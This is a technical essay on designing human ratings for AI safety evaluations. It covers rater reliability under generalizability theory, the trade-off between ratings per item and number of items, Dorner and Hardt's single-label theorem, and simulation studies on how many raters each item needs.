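Sadab and Sakhawat put the reliability of their ranking at 0.336. In the formula for R, a larger N shrinks the system-by-prompt term and the last term towards zero but does not change σ²(sr)/K. In the audit, σ²(sr) is (20.25 − 0.64)/290, or about 0.068. With three raters, this term contributes 0.023 to the error variance however many sentences they rate. By the audit's figures, rating unlimited sentences would raise the reliability only to about 0.35.

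Extra sentences would also make the usual test more misleading. If the eight models were equally good and raters differed as much as these did, the F ratio against the residual would average about 32 with 290 sentences and about 300 with 2,900. The differences between the models would look increasingly significant, even though they reflected only the preferences of three particular raters.

### The estimate of 27 raters

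Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that, with the current 290 sentences, 27 raters would give a reliability of 0.8 and 70 would give 0.9. Both figures depend on σ²(s), the true variance between models, which they can barely estimate from their data.

The standard estimate, which appears in Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, is

σ²(s) = [MS(s) − MS(sr) − MS(sp) + MS(spr,e)] / (NK),

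where MS stands for the mean square of each source. The audit's table omits MS(sp), but a mean square cannot be negative. The estimate is therefore at most (11.85 − 20.25 + 0.64)/870, or about −0.009. A true variance can't be below zero, and the NCME course explains that such results arise from chance variation in the sample and that analysts often replace them with zero. But if σ²(s) is zero, the reliability is zero with any number of raters, and neither 27 nor 2,700 would be enough.

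Sadab and Sakhawat must have used a positive value for the variance between models, though they don't report it. They probably used the plain variance of the eight published averages, 0.0119, since putting that into the formula with the other components implied by their table reproduces both the reliability of 0.336 and the figure of 27 raters. But that variance includes the effect of having only three raters, which the standard estimate subtracts. Counting this effect as real variation between models understates how many raters are needed.

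The true figure could still be lower than 27, because three raters also give a poor estimate of how much raters differ. A rough 95% confidence interval for σ²(s), calculated from the ratio of the two mean squares, runs from zero to about 0.04. Eight raters would be enough if σ²(s) were at the top of that range, but it would take nearly 60 if σ²(s) were half the value that Sadab and Sakhawat seem to have used. The audit gives good reason to think three raters were too few, but we can't tell from it how many would have been enough.

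It does give some guidance on how to divide the budget. Each model received 870 ratings, and the best split by the square-root rule is about 26 raters on 33 sentences. If the variance between models really were 0.0119, that design would have a reliability of 0.67, twice that of the original. A sensible next step would be a pilot with perhaps 20 raters and a few dozen sentences, which would cost less than the original and estimate σ²(sr) far better.

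### Fixed or random raters

The 19 significant differences were calculated correctly for the question of whether these three people would still prefer the same models if they rated more sentences. An analyst who asks that question treats the raters as *fixed*, meaning that they are the only people of interest. If the raters are instead treated as *random*, they are a sample from a larger population, and the analyst wants to know what that population would prefer.

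Treating the raters as fixed moves σ²(sr)/K from the error to the numerator of R, where it is added to σ²(s), because the panel's tastes are now part of what the evaluator wants to measure. For the emoji data, this raises the reliability from 0.34 or less to about 0.92. Both calculations use the same ratings, but the higher figure applies only to this panel, not to raters in general.

By Lee and Harris's criterion, raters are fixed if every repetition of the measurement would use exactly the same people. This can reasonably describe a safety test. For example, a company might let a three-person committee define what its chatbot may say and have the same three people review every new version. Their shared verdict is then the standard, and it doesn't matter that three other people would have reached a different one. But it would no longer be appropriate to treat the raters as fixed once a committee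 member left.

Treating raters as fixed is not appropriate when three crowd workers' ratings are used to support a claim about what "users" or "people" find harmful. The claim covers more people than those three workers, and next month's test will probably use others. Brennan's 2000 paper concludes that treating raters as random is almost always preferable. Kishore accepts fixed panels, in his case panels of model judges, provided that those reporting the results limit their claims to the panel and state that limit.

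Treating raters as random does not make them representative, however. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treat their raters as random for the usual reason, which is that they want to generalize beyond the raters they used. But the two human raters were professional examiners for the Chinese exam being scored, so the results for them extend at most to similar examiners. The three raters in the emoji audit were all university-educated and close in age. If older or less educated Bangla speakers have different tastes, treating those raters as random understates the uncertainty about Bangla speakers in general.

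If a test has only one rater, the evaluator has to use the fixed interpretation. That rater's preferences for certain systems can't be distinguished from real differences between the systems, because there is no other rater to compare them with. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and shows that a larger sample does not solve it. Repeating the study with a different single rater each time and averaging the reliability figures does not solve it either, because each figure still treats one person's preferences as real differences between systems. Brennan suggests running a separate, smaller study with at least two conditions of whatever the main study held constant. For a safety test with a single rater, that means having other people judge some of the same prompts for every system.

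## The case for one rating on each of many items

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 replies, each from a different person, so that no one person's tastes affect the result much. This plan can't show how opinion splits on any one reply, but there is a strong argument that it is the best use of the money for estimating an average harm rate or ranking models.

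### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator draws N replies at random from everything a chatbot produces and has K people rate each one, using different people for each reply. The average of all the ratings estimates the harm rate, which here means the share of "unsafe" judgments the public would give across all the chatbot's replies.

The estimate can miss for two reasons. The sample may contain unusually harmful or harmless replies, and the people who rated a reply may be unusually strict or lenient about it. As before, σ²(i) is the *item variance*, here the variance in the share of people who would call each reply unsafe. Let σ²(w) be the *within-item variance*, which measures how much ratings of the same reply differ. It combines strictness, opinion and error, because each reply has its own raters. Averaging K ratings divides the within-item variance by K, and averaging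 N replies divides everything by N, so the variance of the overall average is

σ²(i)/N + σ²(w)/(NK).

If the budget allows B ratings in total, then N = B/K, and the variance becomes

(K × σ²(i) + σ²(w)) / B.

Raising K makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged, so the variance is smallest at K = 1. Rating a new reply helps to average out differences between raters and between replies, whereas rating the same reply again helps only with differences between raters. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) prove the same result by showing that two ratings of one item always have a positive covariance, because they share that item's difficulty.

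For example, suppose the harm rate is 20%, the item variance is 0.032 and the within-item variance is 0.128, four times as large. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points if each rating is for a different reply. It rises to 1.7 points with five ratings on each of 200 replies, and to 4.2 points with 50 ratings on each of 20.

Single ratings are also enough to calculate the standard error. For yes-or-no judgments, the item variance and the within-item variance add up to p(1 − p), where p is the harm rate. With one rating on each of N replies, the variance of the average is therefore p(1 − p)/N, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how much of it comes from the raters. The formula requires a different rater for each reply, because if raters judged more than one, differences in their strictness would add another term.

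The formula also depends on what "harm rate" means. A regulator might want to know the share of replies that most people would call unsafe, rather than the average share of people who object. If 20% of the public would object to any given reply, the regulator's figure is zero. Single ratings would put it at about 20%, and rating more items would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to zero. Majority labels from three raters would put it at 10%, and from five raters at 6%.

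### Two systems and the same prompts

A comparison between two chatbots is more precise if both answer the same prompts, because a prompt that tends to produce harmful replies then counts against both. Zouhar and colleagues prove this too, under a simple model in which each prompt is equally difficult for every system. Under this model, prompt difficulty cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the variance from the ratings, so 1,000 ratings are equally useful whether they cover 1,000 prompts or 200.

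Real prompts affect systems differently, and the resulting system-by-prompt variance does not cancel when two systems are compared. Only adding prompts reduces this variance, so single ratings are again the better choice, but the advantage may be small if the two systems are closely related and tend to fail on the same prompts.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this using professional translators' ratings of errors in machine translations. The ratings covered 181 documents, translated by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese, with three raters for each document. The researchers repeatedly simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and checked how often one study's significant differences between systems all pointed the same way in another study. Studies with one rating on each of n documents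 were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

This is good evidence that the argument holds for real raters, who differed noticeably in harshness. But Riley and colleagues could not test more than two ratings per item, and their raters were trained experts applying a detailed scheme. They warn that the advice may not apply to non-experts or to very different tasks. Their result also concerns only rankings. They cite earlier work in which accurate scores for individual translations required at least 15 crowd-worker ratings per item.

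### Dorner and Hardt's theorem

The variance formula applies to averages of ratings, but many safety tests combine the ratings of each item into a majority label and use the labels as an answer key. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that majority labels usually aren't worth paying for if the aim is to find out which of two binary classifiers is better, even though a majority label is more accurate than a single rating. A *binary classifier* is a program that sorts items into two classes, such as a filter that marks chatbot replies as safe or unsafe.

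In their setting, every item has a correct label, which they take to be the answer that most of the whole population of raters would give. The tester draws N items at random, asks K randomly chosen people to label each one, and keeps the majority label. K is odd to avoid ties. The tester then picks the classifier that agrees with more of these labels. The budget fixes N × K, and the question is which K gives the best chance of picking the truly more accurate classifier.

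Suppose filter A is right about 90% of replies, filter B is right about 80%, and each rater is right 80% of the time, with all errors independent. The filters give the same answer on 74% of replies, so those replies can't affect the comparison. Only A is right on 18%, and only B is right on 8%. Because raters sometimes err, A gains a point on 16% of replies and B on 10%, so A leads by an average of six points per 100 replies.

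With three raters, the majority label is right 90% of the time and A's lead grows to 7.9 points per 100 replies. But the same budget covers only a third as many replies, so chance affects the result more. The results for a budget of 300 ratings are as follows.

| Ratings per reply (K) | Replies (N) | Accuracy of labels | A's average lead per 100 replies | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
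| 1 | 300 | 80% | 6.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 100 | 90% | 7.9 | 93% |
| 5 | 60 | 94% | 8.8 | 89% |

An evaluator who insisted on three ratings per reply would need about 520 ratings to have a 98% chance of picking A.

The same trade-off holds for other levels of accuracy. If each rater is right with probability q, using three raters per reply multiplies the average lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Having a third as many replies multiplies the random error in the lead by √3, or about 1.73, so the gain in accuracy never makes up for the loss of replies.

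### What Cramér's theorem adds

That argument suggests that single ratings are better, but it does not yet prove that they reduce the chance of picking the wrong filter. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such problems, gives only an upper limit on that chance. The limit might be looser for one value of K than for another, so single ratings could have a lower limit without having a lower chance of error.

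Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly very unlikely outcomes become rarer as a sample grows. Let x be the probability that A gains a point on a reply, y the probability that B does, and z the probability that neither does. The chance that A fails to win is then at most ρ^N, where

ρ = 2√(xy) + z,

and for large N the chance really does shrink at this rate. In the example, ρ is 0.9930 with single ratings and 0.9876 with majority labels from three raters. For the price of one reply with three ratings, the evaluator could have three replies with one rating each, which reduce the chance of failure by a factor of 0.9930³, or 0.979. This is a bigger reduction than 0.9876, so single ratings are better in the long run.

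The proof extends this to every odd K above one. If raters only guess, a majority vote is no better than a single guess, so both plans are useless. Dorner and Hardt show that the advantage of single ratings, as measured by these rates, grows steadily as raters become more accurate.

The theorem covers only "sufficiently large" budgets, because it relies on Cramér's theorem, which describes what happens as N grows. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for every budget. They checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes, with up to 11 ratings per item, and found no real exception where their assumptions held.

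The same rates can be used to calculate sample sizes. To keep the chance that A fails to win in the example to at most 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,665 replies with one rating each, while Cramér's bound requires 426. About 210 are actually needed. The difference between the bounds is larger when there are many classifiers to compare. Dorner and Hardt consider a case where the raters and all but the best classifier are 75% accurate, and the best classifier is 85% accurate. With one label on each of 1,500 items, Cramér's bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 classifiers, but Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee this even for two.

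Single ratings identify the better filter but understate its accuracy. Filter A, which is right 90% of the time, would agree with only 74% of single ratings, and filter B with 68%. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for testers who need a classifier's exact accuracy rather than its rank.

In their April 2026 revision, Dorner and Hardt leave the theorem, its assumptions and the bounds unchanged but are more explicit about the raters. They advise testers to make sure that raters are right more often than wrong "across the dataset" and that their mistakes are random rather than biased. The 2024 conference version ended with a blunter warning, since removed, that benchmark results could otherwise be inversely related to true performance.

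Earlier research on relabelling reached more mixed conclusions, but it concerned data used to *train* classifiers. As Dorner and Hardt recount, Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that when labels were very noisy, some decision-tree programs learned more from many labels per item than from single labels on more items. Lin and colleagues found in 2014 that the benefit depended on the subject and on the learning program's settings. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, which is about comparing already-trained classifiers.

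### Is there a correct label, and do raters usually find it?

Dorner and Hardt treat the majority opinion as the correct label, so if 60% of the public would call the ginger tea reply unsafe, a filter that marks it safe is wrong, even though 40% of people agree with it. The theorem still applies to such replies, but the better filter is the one that predicts majority opinion more accurately. Measuring how well a filter reflects disagreement requires a different test. Simulations that score models on the whole spread of ratings sometimes favour many more raters per item. Dorner and Hardt call it a myth that one label is enough for a detailed understanding of what raters think.

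If the correct label is defined as the majority opinion of a population, raters drawn at random from that population are right more often than wrong on every item, except where opinion is exactly tied. This can fail when the standard comes from somewhere else, such as a company's safety policy or a panel of doctors. Some DICES raters, for instance, judged the user instead of the chatbot. If 60% of raters make that mistake on a conversation, a single rating is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% and a majority of five 32%, so extra ratings make the answer key worse. Better instructions or different raters would help, but the evaluator has to discover the problem first. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several ratings on a small sample of items before the main test to find unclear instructions and unsuitable raters.

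Rater accuracy also varies from item to item, as it did with the Jigsaw comments, and this usually strengthens the case for single ratings. Suppose raters are always right on half of the replies and right 60% of the time on the other half, for an average accuracy of 80%. If they were 80% accurate on every reply, a majority of three would be right 90% of the time. Here it is right only 82% of the time, because majority voting adds nothing on the easy replies and little on the hard ones.

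A possible exception is when majority voting fails mainly on replies that only the worse filter gets right. Those failures lower the worse filter's score and make aggregation look better. Dorner and Hardt exclude this case by assumption. They expect the assumption to hold for three raters whenever rater accuracy varies about as much on replies that only the better filter gets right as on replies that only the worse one does.

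### Do raters and models make the same mistakes?

The worked example assumed that raters' errors are independent of the filters' errors. This is unrealistic, since a confusing reply may cause both to err. The full theorem requires only that, among the replies on which the filters disagree, raters are at least as accurate where the better filter is right as where the worse filter is right.

That is plausible if the better filter fails only on the hardest replies, because raters will struggle with them too. But a filter may be better because it detects subtle harms that divide people. Suppose the better filter catches missing medical advice and the worse one catches only crude insults. Only the better filter is right on 15% of replies, and raters judge those correctly 60% of the time. Only the worse filter is right on another 5%, which raters judge correctly 95% of the time.

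With single ratings, the better filter gains an average of 3 points per 100 replies on the first group and loses 4.5 on the second. The worse filter is therefore ahead by 1.5 points. Because this error is a bias, adding more replies with one rating each only makes the wrong result more certain. Three ratings per reply reduce the worse filter's lead to 0.5 points, and five put the better filter ahead by 0.5 points.

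A worse filter trained on labels from the same crowd could have a similar advantage, because it may have learned the crowd's habitual mistakes. In Dorner and Hardt's numerical search, single ratings still did better in two thirds of the combinations that broke this assumption, but those combinations came from an evenly spaced grid, not from real filters. An evaluator could check the assumption by collecting extra ratings on a sample of the replies where two filters disagree. If raters are much more divided on the replies that only one filter marks unsafe than on those that only the other marks unsafe, single ratings may favour the wrong filter.

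Rating only the replies on which the filters disagree can also save money. In the first example, the filters agree on 74% of replies, so about 222 of the 300 single ratings have no effect on the comparison. If replies are free, the evaluator could run both filters on about 1,150 of them and pay for ratings only on the 300 or so where the filters disagree. That would raise the chance of picking A from 98% to more than 99.9%. Dorner and Hardt do not allow this because they want a test set that works for classifiers nobody has seen yet.

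### When new items cost money

So far a new item has cost nothing beyond its rating. Dorner and Hardt say that their advice may not hold if items themselves are expensive, and in safety testing they often are. Let c(i) be the cost of obtaining an item and c(r) the cost of one rating. A test then costs N × (c(i) + K × c(r)). For a total budget C, the variance of the average score is

(σ²(i) + σ²(w)/K) × (c(i) + K × c(r)) / C.

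Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on K. One is K × c(r) × σ²(i), which grows with K, and the other is c(i) × σ²(w)/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √[ (c(i)/c(r)) × (σ²(w)/σ²(i)) ].

If an item costs $9, a rating costs $1, and the within-item variance is four times the item variance, the best K is √(9 × 4) = 6. The table shows what $3,000 would buy, assuming the earlier harm rate of 20%.

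| Ratings per item (K) | Cost of item and its ratings | Items (N) | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 3 | $12 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 6 | $15 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 12 | $21 | 142 | 1.7 |
| 25 | $34 | 88 | 2.1 |

With one rating per item, an evaluator would need 600 items and $6,000 to match the precision of six ratings per item. Anything from three to 12 ratings per item works nearly as well as six, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough to avoid choosing far too few or far too many.

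A small pilot with two ratings per item is enough to estimate the variances. For yes-or-no judgments, the within-item variance is half the share of items on which the two raters differ. If 20% of ratings are "unsafe" and the raters differ on 25.6% of items, the within-item variance is 0.128. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the item variance is 0.16 − 0.128 = 0.032.

With these variances, a second rating is worthwhile once an item costs more than half as much as a rating. If the item variance were four times the within-item variance, an item would have to cost more than eight times as much as a rating. The case for single ratings is therefore weaker for a set of borderline replies than for a set that mixes clearly harmful replies with harmless ones.

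A similar threshold applies to choosing between classifiers. For filters A and B, Cramér's rates imply that three ratings per reply are better than one when a reply costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a rating. When a reply costs nine times as much, five ratings per reply are best.

### What makes safety items expensive

Prompts copied from chat logs or written by a language model may cost a few cents each, in which case the formula gives a K below one, which means one rating per item. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies, costs more because many attempts fail. The $9 item could be a conversation produced by a red-teamer who earns $60 an hour and gets a usable one every nine minutes, with raters who earn $20 an hour and take three minutes to judge it. These wages are illustrative, and an evaluator should use the project's actual costs.

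Specialist topics can raise the ratio a lot. If a chemist paid the same $60 an hour needs three hours to construct and check one realistic attack, the item costs $180, and the best K at $1 a rating is about 27. But a long technical conversation also takes longer to judge. If each rating costs $5, the best K falls to 12. The comparison should therefore include reading time, because each additional rater has to read the conversation.

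Reusing prompts lowers the cost of each item. If a developer tests ten versions of a chatbot on the same $9 prompts, each version's share is 90 cents per prompt, but raters still have to judge every version's replies. The best number of ratings per reply then drops from six to two. To compare versions, the formula should use the system-by-prompt variance instead of the item variance. That variance is often smaller for closely related models, which would raise the best number of ratings again.

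*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing money between cheap automatic scores and expensive labels. In its example, the best plan was to label about 17% of the items, but the study had labelled only 5%.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot get more items, whatever the budget. A test based on real incidents can include only the incidents that have happened, and a panel of specialists may have time to write only 50 prompts. Once the evaluator has used every available item, only more ratings per item can make the estimate more precise. They cannot reduce the variance below σ²(i)/N, which for 50 items in the running example corresponds to a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

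## Simulations that favour more raters per item

Dorner and Hardt's theorem applies to tests that reduce each item to a majority label. Some evaluators instead want to know which of two models better matches the whole spread of opinion. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have argued in a series of papers that such comparisons need far more than five ratings per item. They rely on simulation because few public datasets have many ratings per item for many items, and collecting a dataset for every combination of N and K would be too expensive.

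Their results concern only the ranking of two models that predict ratings, such as safety filters or model judges (language models that rate items in place of people). The results do not cover chatbots whose replies people rate. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to chatbots by simulating the ratings of each one's replies, but they do not test this.

### How the simulator works

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced the original simulator in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* to study how far evaluators can trust p-values when they compare two systems. It produces three tables of numbers between 0 and 1, each with N rows and K columns. One holds "gold" ratings from a pool of people, and the other two hold responses from model A and model B.

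1. Draw an average rating and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each item.
2. Draw K gold ratings of each item from a bell curve with that average and spread.
3. Draw K responses from model A using the same curves, so that A is an ideal model whose answers vary exactly as people's do.
4. Shift each item's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε, and draw K responses from model B around the shifted averages.
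5. Score both models against the gold ratings and record the difference.
6. Mix the responses of A and B, draw two imaginary models from the mixture, and record the difference between those. This shows what chance alone produces.
7. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value of a run is the share of chance differences at least as large as the one in step 5.

A is better by construction, so a sensitive test should produce small p-values. The researchers average the p-value over all runs and look for values of N and K that bring the average below 0.05. If the differences follow bell curves of similar width, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 75% power in a one-sided test, slightly below the usual target of 80%.

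Wein and colleagues used simulations to test how closely an analyst with a single test set could estimate the true p-value. Every simulation had 1,000 items with five responses each. They first drew the averages and spreads from arbitrary ranges, then from curves fitted to the Stanford toxicity data, where five people rated each of 107,620 comments. In the first experiment, with ε at 0.05, a method that used only one response per item missed the true p-value by 0.06 even with the best metric, an error larger than the 0.05 significance threshold. A method that used all five responses came within 0.002.

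This is a good reason to use every rating evaluators have already collected, but it is not evidence for buying five ratings per item instead of one, because the better method used five times as many ratings.

### Twenty-five raters on a thousand items

Homan and colleagues made the fairer comparison by fixing the total number of ratings and varying how many went to each item. They fitted the simulator to seven datasets. Five contain social media posts and comments rated for toxicity, offensiveness, hate speech or misogyny, one contains conversations with chatbots rated for abuse, and one contains Amazon product reviews. Most have only three to six ratings per item, which is too few to show how opinions on any one item are distributed, so the researchers assumed a bell curve and counted values beyond either end of the scale as falling at that end.

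The simulations used three main metrics to score the models. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a model's average response to an item and the raters' average. *Wins* is the share of items on which model A comes closer to the raters than model B does. The mean *earth mover's distance* measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution of responses into the raters' distribution.

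With ε at 0.1, the best number of raters per item (K) was 100 on all three metrics for six of the seven datasets. On the toxicity data, mean absolute error needed 2,000 ratings, spread over 20 comments. Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten responses per item from the raters and from each model are too few for many common metrics. They add that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to reach significance with mean absolute error.

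The figure of 25 is a rough guide, not a general minimum. The smallest total that reached significance with mean absolute error ranged from 200 to 100,000 ratings, depending on the dataset and on ε, the difference between the models. For one dataset, no total tested was enough when ε was 0.05. On the toxicity data, the smallest sufficient total rose from 500 ratings with ε at 0.2 to 2,000 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.05. Two versions of the same filter may well differ by less than 0.05.

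Homan and colleagues also say that the wins metric works better with more items and fewer responses, but their detailed results support this only when the models differ a lot. With ε at 0.2, the best K for wins was between 1 and 50, usually lower than for mean absolute error. With ε at 0.1, the best K for wins was 100 for every dataset but one. Homan and colleagues attribute the difference between the metrics to a win being a yes-or-no result. If model A misses the raters' average by 0.10 and model B by 0.12, a new sample that changes A's error to 0.11 changes the mean absolute error but not the winner. Extra responses therefore do more to stabilize mean absolute error than to stabilize wins.

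Homan and colleagues resampled the items and then the responses within each item. This method reached 90% power with fewer ratings than ordinary tests, which use only each item's average response, so part of the gain in their study comes from the test rather than from more raters.

### Why distances need precise averages

These results seem to contradict the variance formula, which favours one rating on each of many items. The apparent conflict comes from how the simulator makes B worse. B's errors go up on some items and down on others, so its average score is almost the same as A's.

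Suppose ratings of the same reply have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about the average in the curves fitted to the toxicity data. Model A is ideal, so its responses vary just as the human ratings do. Model B's responses have the same spread but are centred 0.1 too high on half the replies and 0.1 too low on the other half. With one rating and one response from each model on 1,000 replies, A's mean absolute error is 0.226 and B's is 0.240. A's error is large because a single response often differs from a single person's rating, and its lead of 0.014 over B is only twice the standard error of that difference.

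With 40 replies, each given 25 ratings and 25 responses from each model, A's error falls to 0.045 and B's to 0.102. A's lead is now 0.057, almost six times its standard error. Averaging removes most of the noise that hid B's mistakes, which more than makes up for having fewer replies.

If B were instead 0.1 too high on *every* reply, the evaluator could compare the models' average scores. The difference would be about 11 times its standard error with either plan, and if B's error varied in size from reply to reply, more replies would be better. The simulations are therefore consistent with the earlier advice about average harm rates. They concern a model that is too strict in some places and too lenient in others, such as a filter that blocks harmless medical questions and lets through an equal number of dangerous ones.

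The example also suggests why one of the seven datasets, a large collection of comments rated for hate speech, needed only five to ten responses per item. In the curves fitted to this dataset, the standard deviation of ratings of the same comment averages only about 0.06, so a few ratings are enough to estimate the comment's average rating.

### The best K for each metric

Many safety tests ask raters for a category, such as "yes", "no" or "unsure", rather than a score. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues extended the simulator to such answers. They tried four metrics and totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 per item.

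*Accuracy* is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* compares the full spread of the model's answers with that of the raters' answers. If 60% of people call the tea reply unsafe and a model does so 90% of the time, the total variation is 0.3. *Wins* again counts the items on which one model comes closer than the other. *KL-divergence* also compares full spreads, but heavily penalises a model for rarely giving an answer that many people give.

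Pandita and colleagues ran the simulations on five sets of answers. Two were the toxicity comments and DICES. The third was D3code, in which people in 21 countries judged 4,554 items for offensiveness, and the other two were answers to two questions about job-related tweets. For each metric, they found the smallest total number of ratings that brought the average p-value below 0.05, then the K that gave the lowest p-value at that total. The table shows this K for the preprint's main setting, with that total in brackets.

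| Dataset | Answer options | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) | 1 (2,500) | 200 (1,000) |
| DICES | 3 | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) | 20 (1,000) | 300 (1,000) |
| D3code | 2 | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) | 60 (2,500) | 100 (1,000) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 1 (250) | 40 (250) | 1 (250) | 1 (250) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 100 (500) | 240 (250) | 80 (500) | 500 (500) |

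The best number of ratings per item depends more on the metric than on the dataset. Accuracy did best with one or two ratings per item on four of the five datasets, while total variation needed at least 40 on all five. In the abstract published in March 2026, Pandita and colleagues report that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on every dataset for at least one metric, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item.

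The best K also depends on whether the aim is to show that two models differ or to estimate the size of the difference precisely. Pandita and colleagues separately looked for the K that gave the narrowest confidence interval for the difference. For total variation, it was between one and eight on all five datasets, and for wins it was always one, but for KL-divergence it was still 80 to 100. Someone with 500 ratings of DICES conversations would therefore choose about 80 per conversation to show that the models differ, but about seven to estimate the difference most precisely.

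One set of simulations, using 2,500 ratings in total and the curves fitted to the toxicity data, shows how often the ideal model scored better.

| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
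| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The figures match at K = 1 because both metrics then measure only whether one response agrees with one rating. As K rises, accuracy steadily gets worse, partly because ties are common with few items. Total variation also gets worse, and recovers only at very high K. In these runs, an evaluator using ten or 25 ratings per item instead of one would have picked the better model less often, even with a distribution-sensitive metric, so "more than ten" is not a safe rule by itself.

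### Accuracy and the theorem for single labels

The results for accuracy agree with Dorner and Hardt's conclusion that collecting one label per item is the best way to rank two classifiers, though part of the reason is different. In their theorem, each classifier gives one fixed answer per item, and extra ratings widen the better classifier's lead, but not enough to make up for having fewer items.

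In the simulator, a higher K also means more responses from each model, and the model's most common response counts as its answer. This hides the worse model's mistakes. Suppose 80% of people call a reply safe, and model A does so 80% of the time. Model B behaves like A, except that 30% of its responses are coin tosses, so it says "safe" 71% of the time. With one response each, A agrees with a random rater 68% of the time and B 62.6%. With 25 responses each, the majority answer is "safe" almost every time for the raters and both models. A then matches the raters on 99.9% of such replies and B on 98.7%, so A's lead falls from 5.4 percentage points to 1.3. Pandita and colleagues also explain that aggregation lets B narrow the gap under their model of error.

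The simulator is therefore less favourable to repeated ratings than the theorem is, at least for accuracy. Its results support the recommendation drawn from the theorem but aren't an independent check of the reasoning behind it.

The twelve-option question about tweets is an exception, with a best K of 100 for accuracy. Pandita and colleagues found the same trend in artificial data with one especially common answer, where the best K for accuracy was 1 with two answer options, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. With many options, even an ideal model's single response will often differ from a single rater's, and it takes more ratings to find the most popular answer. This matters little for a test that asks whether a reply is unsafe, because it has few options, but it could matter for one that asks raters to choose among a dozen types of harm.

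### A benchmark of six conversations

In their summary for Google, Korn and Welty advise that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item and can get highly reproducible results from about 1,000 ratings. (They describe the range of 100 to 50,000 as the number of items, but in the research it is the total number of ratings.)

For DICES, the best plan for total variation used 500 ratings with 80 per conversation, which covers about six conversations. On the twelve-option question, the best plans for total variation and KL-divergence each used a single tweet. A safety team would not accept a benchmark with so few items, even if its p-value were low.

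Such plans do well in the simulation because it draws every item from the same distribution and gives B the same kind of flaw everywhere, so six items are a small but fair sample of B's behaviour. But real models tend to have weaknesses in particular areas. If a filter fails only on self-harm, and one conversation in ten concerns self-harm, six random conversations have a 53% chance of including none on that topic. With 71 conversations and seven ratings of each, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

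Homan and colleagues acknowledge that significance tests measure only the risk of an unlucky sample and cannot detect unrepresentative items or raters. Pandita and colleagues say they did not explore other kinds of error in model B, which they call important. Until someone does, evaluators should use the simulations to decide how many ratings to collect per item after they have chosen enough items to cover the hazards they care about. A total of 1,000 ratings will often be too few to provide both enough items and enough ratings per item.

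The total number of ratings needed also depends on how different the models are. The table of best values assumes a perturbation of 0.3, which is fairly large (the researchers also tried 0.1 and 0.2). P-values were higher for smaller perturbations, so detecting a slight improvement will probably take more than 1,000 ratings.

### Human ratings and model responses

K sets both the number of human ratings and the number of responses from each model, so the simulations can't show how much of the benefit comes from the extra raters. This matters for the budget because a human rating might cost a dollar, while another response from a filter costs a fraction of a cent. Many filters don't need repeated runs because they output a probability, such as a 60% chance that a reply is unsafe. Pandita and colleagues list these outputs, known as *soft labels*, among their simulator's omissions.

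A small change to the earlier example shows how much this could matter. The evaluator now knows each model's average response exactly, either from the model's probability output or from thousands of runs. Model B is still 0.1 too high on half the replies and 0.1 too low on the rest, and the evaluator still has 1,000 human ratings. The table gives A's lead divided by its standard error, so larger numbers mean a clearer result.

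| What the evaluator compares | 1 rating on each of 1,000 replies | 25 ratings on each of 40 replies |
|---|---|---|
| K responses from each model, absolute error | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Exact model averages, absolute error | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Exact model averages, squared error | 7.9 | 7.9 |

With exact averages, one rating per response does better than 25 did in the original setup. Most of the earlier weakness of single ratings came from having only one response from each model, which the evaluator could have fixed without hiring anyone. Twenty-five ratings per response still do better than one on absolute error, but not on squared error.

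Squared error works well here because disagreement between raters adds the same amount to both models' expected scores, so the difference between the scores depends only on the square of each model's distance from average opinion. This holds however few people rate each reply. For the tea reply, where opinion is split 60/40, a filter that outputs 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 against a single random rating, while a filter that outputs 99% has an expected squared error of 0.39. Over many replies, single ratings can therefore favour the filter that better reflects how opinion is split, even though one rating can't show the split on a particular reply.

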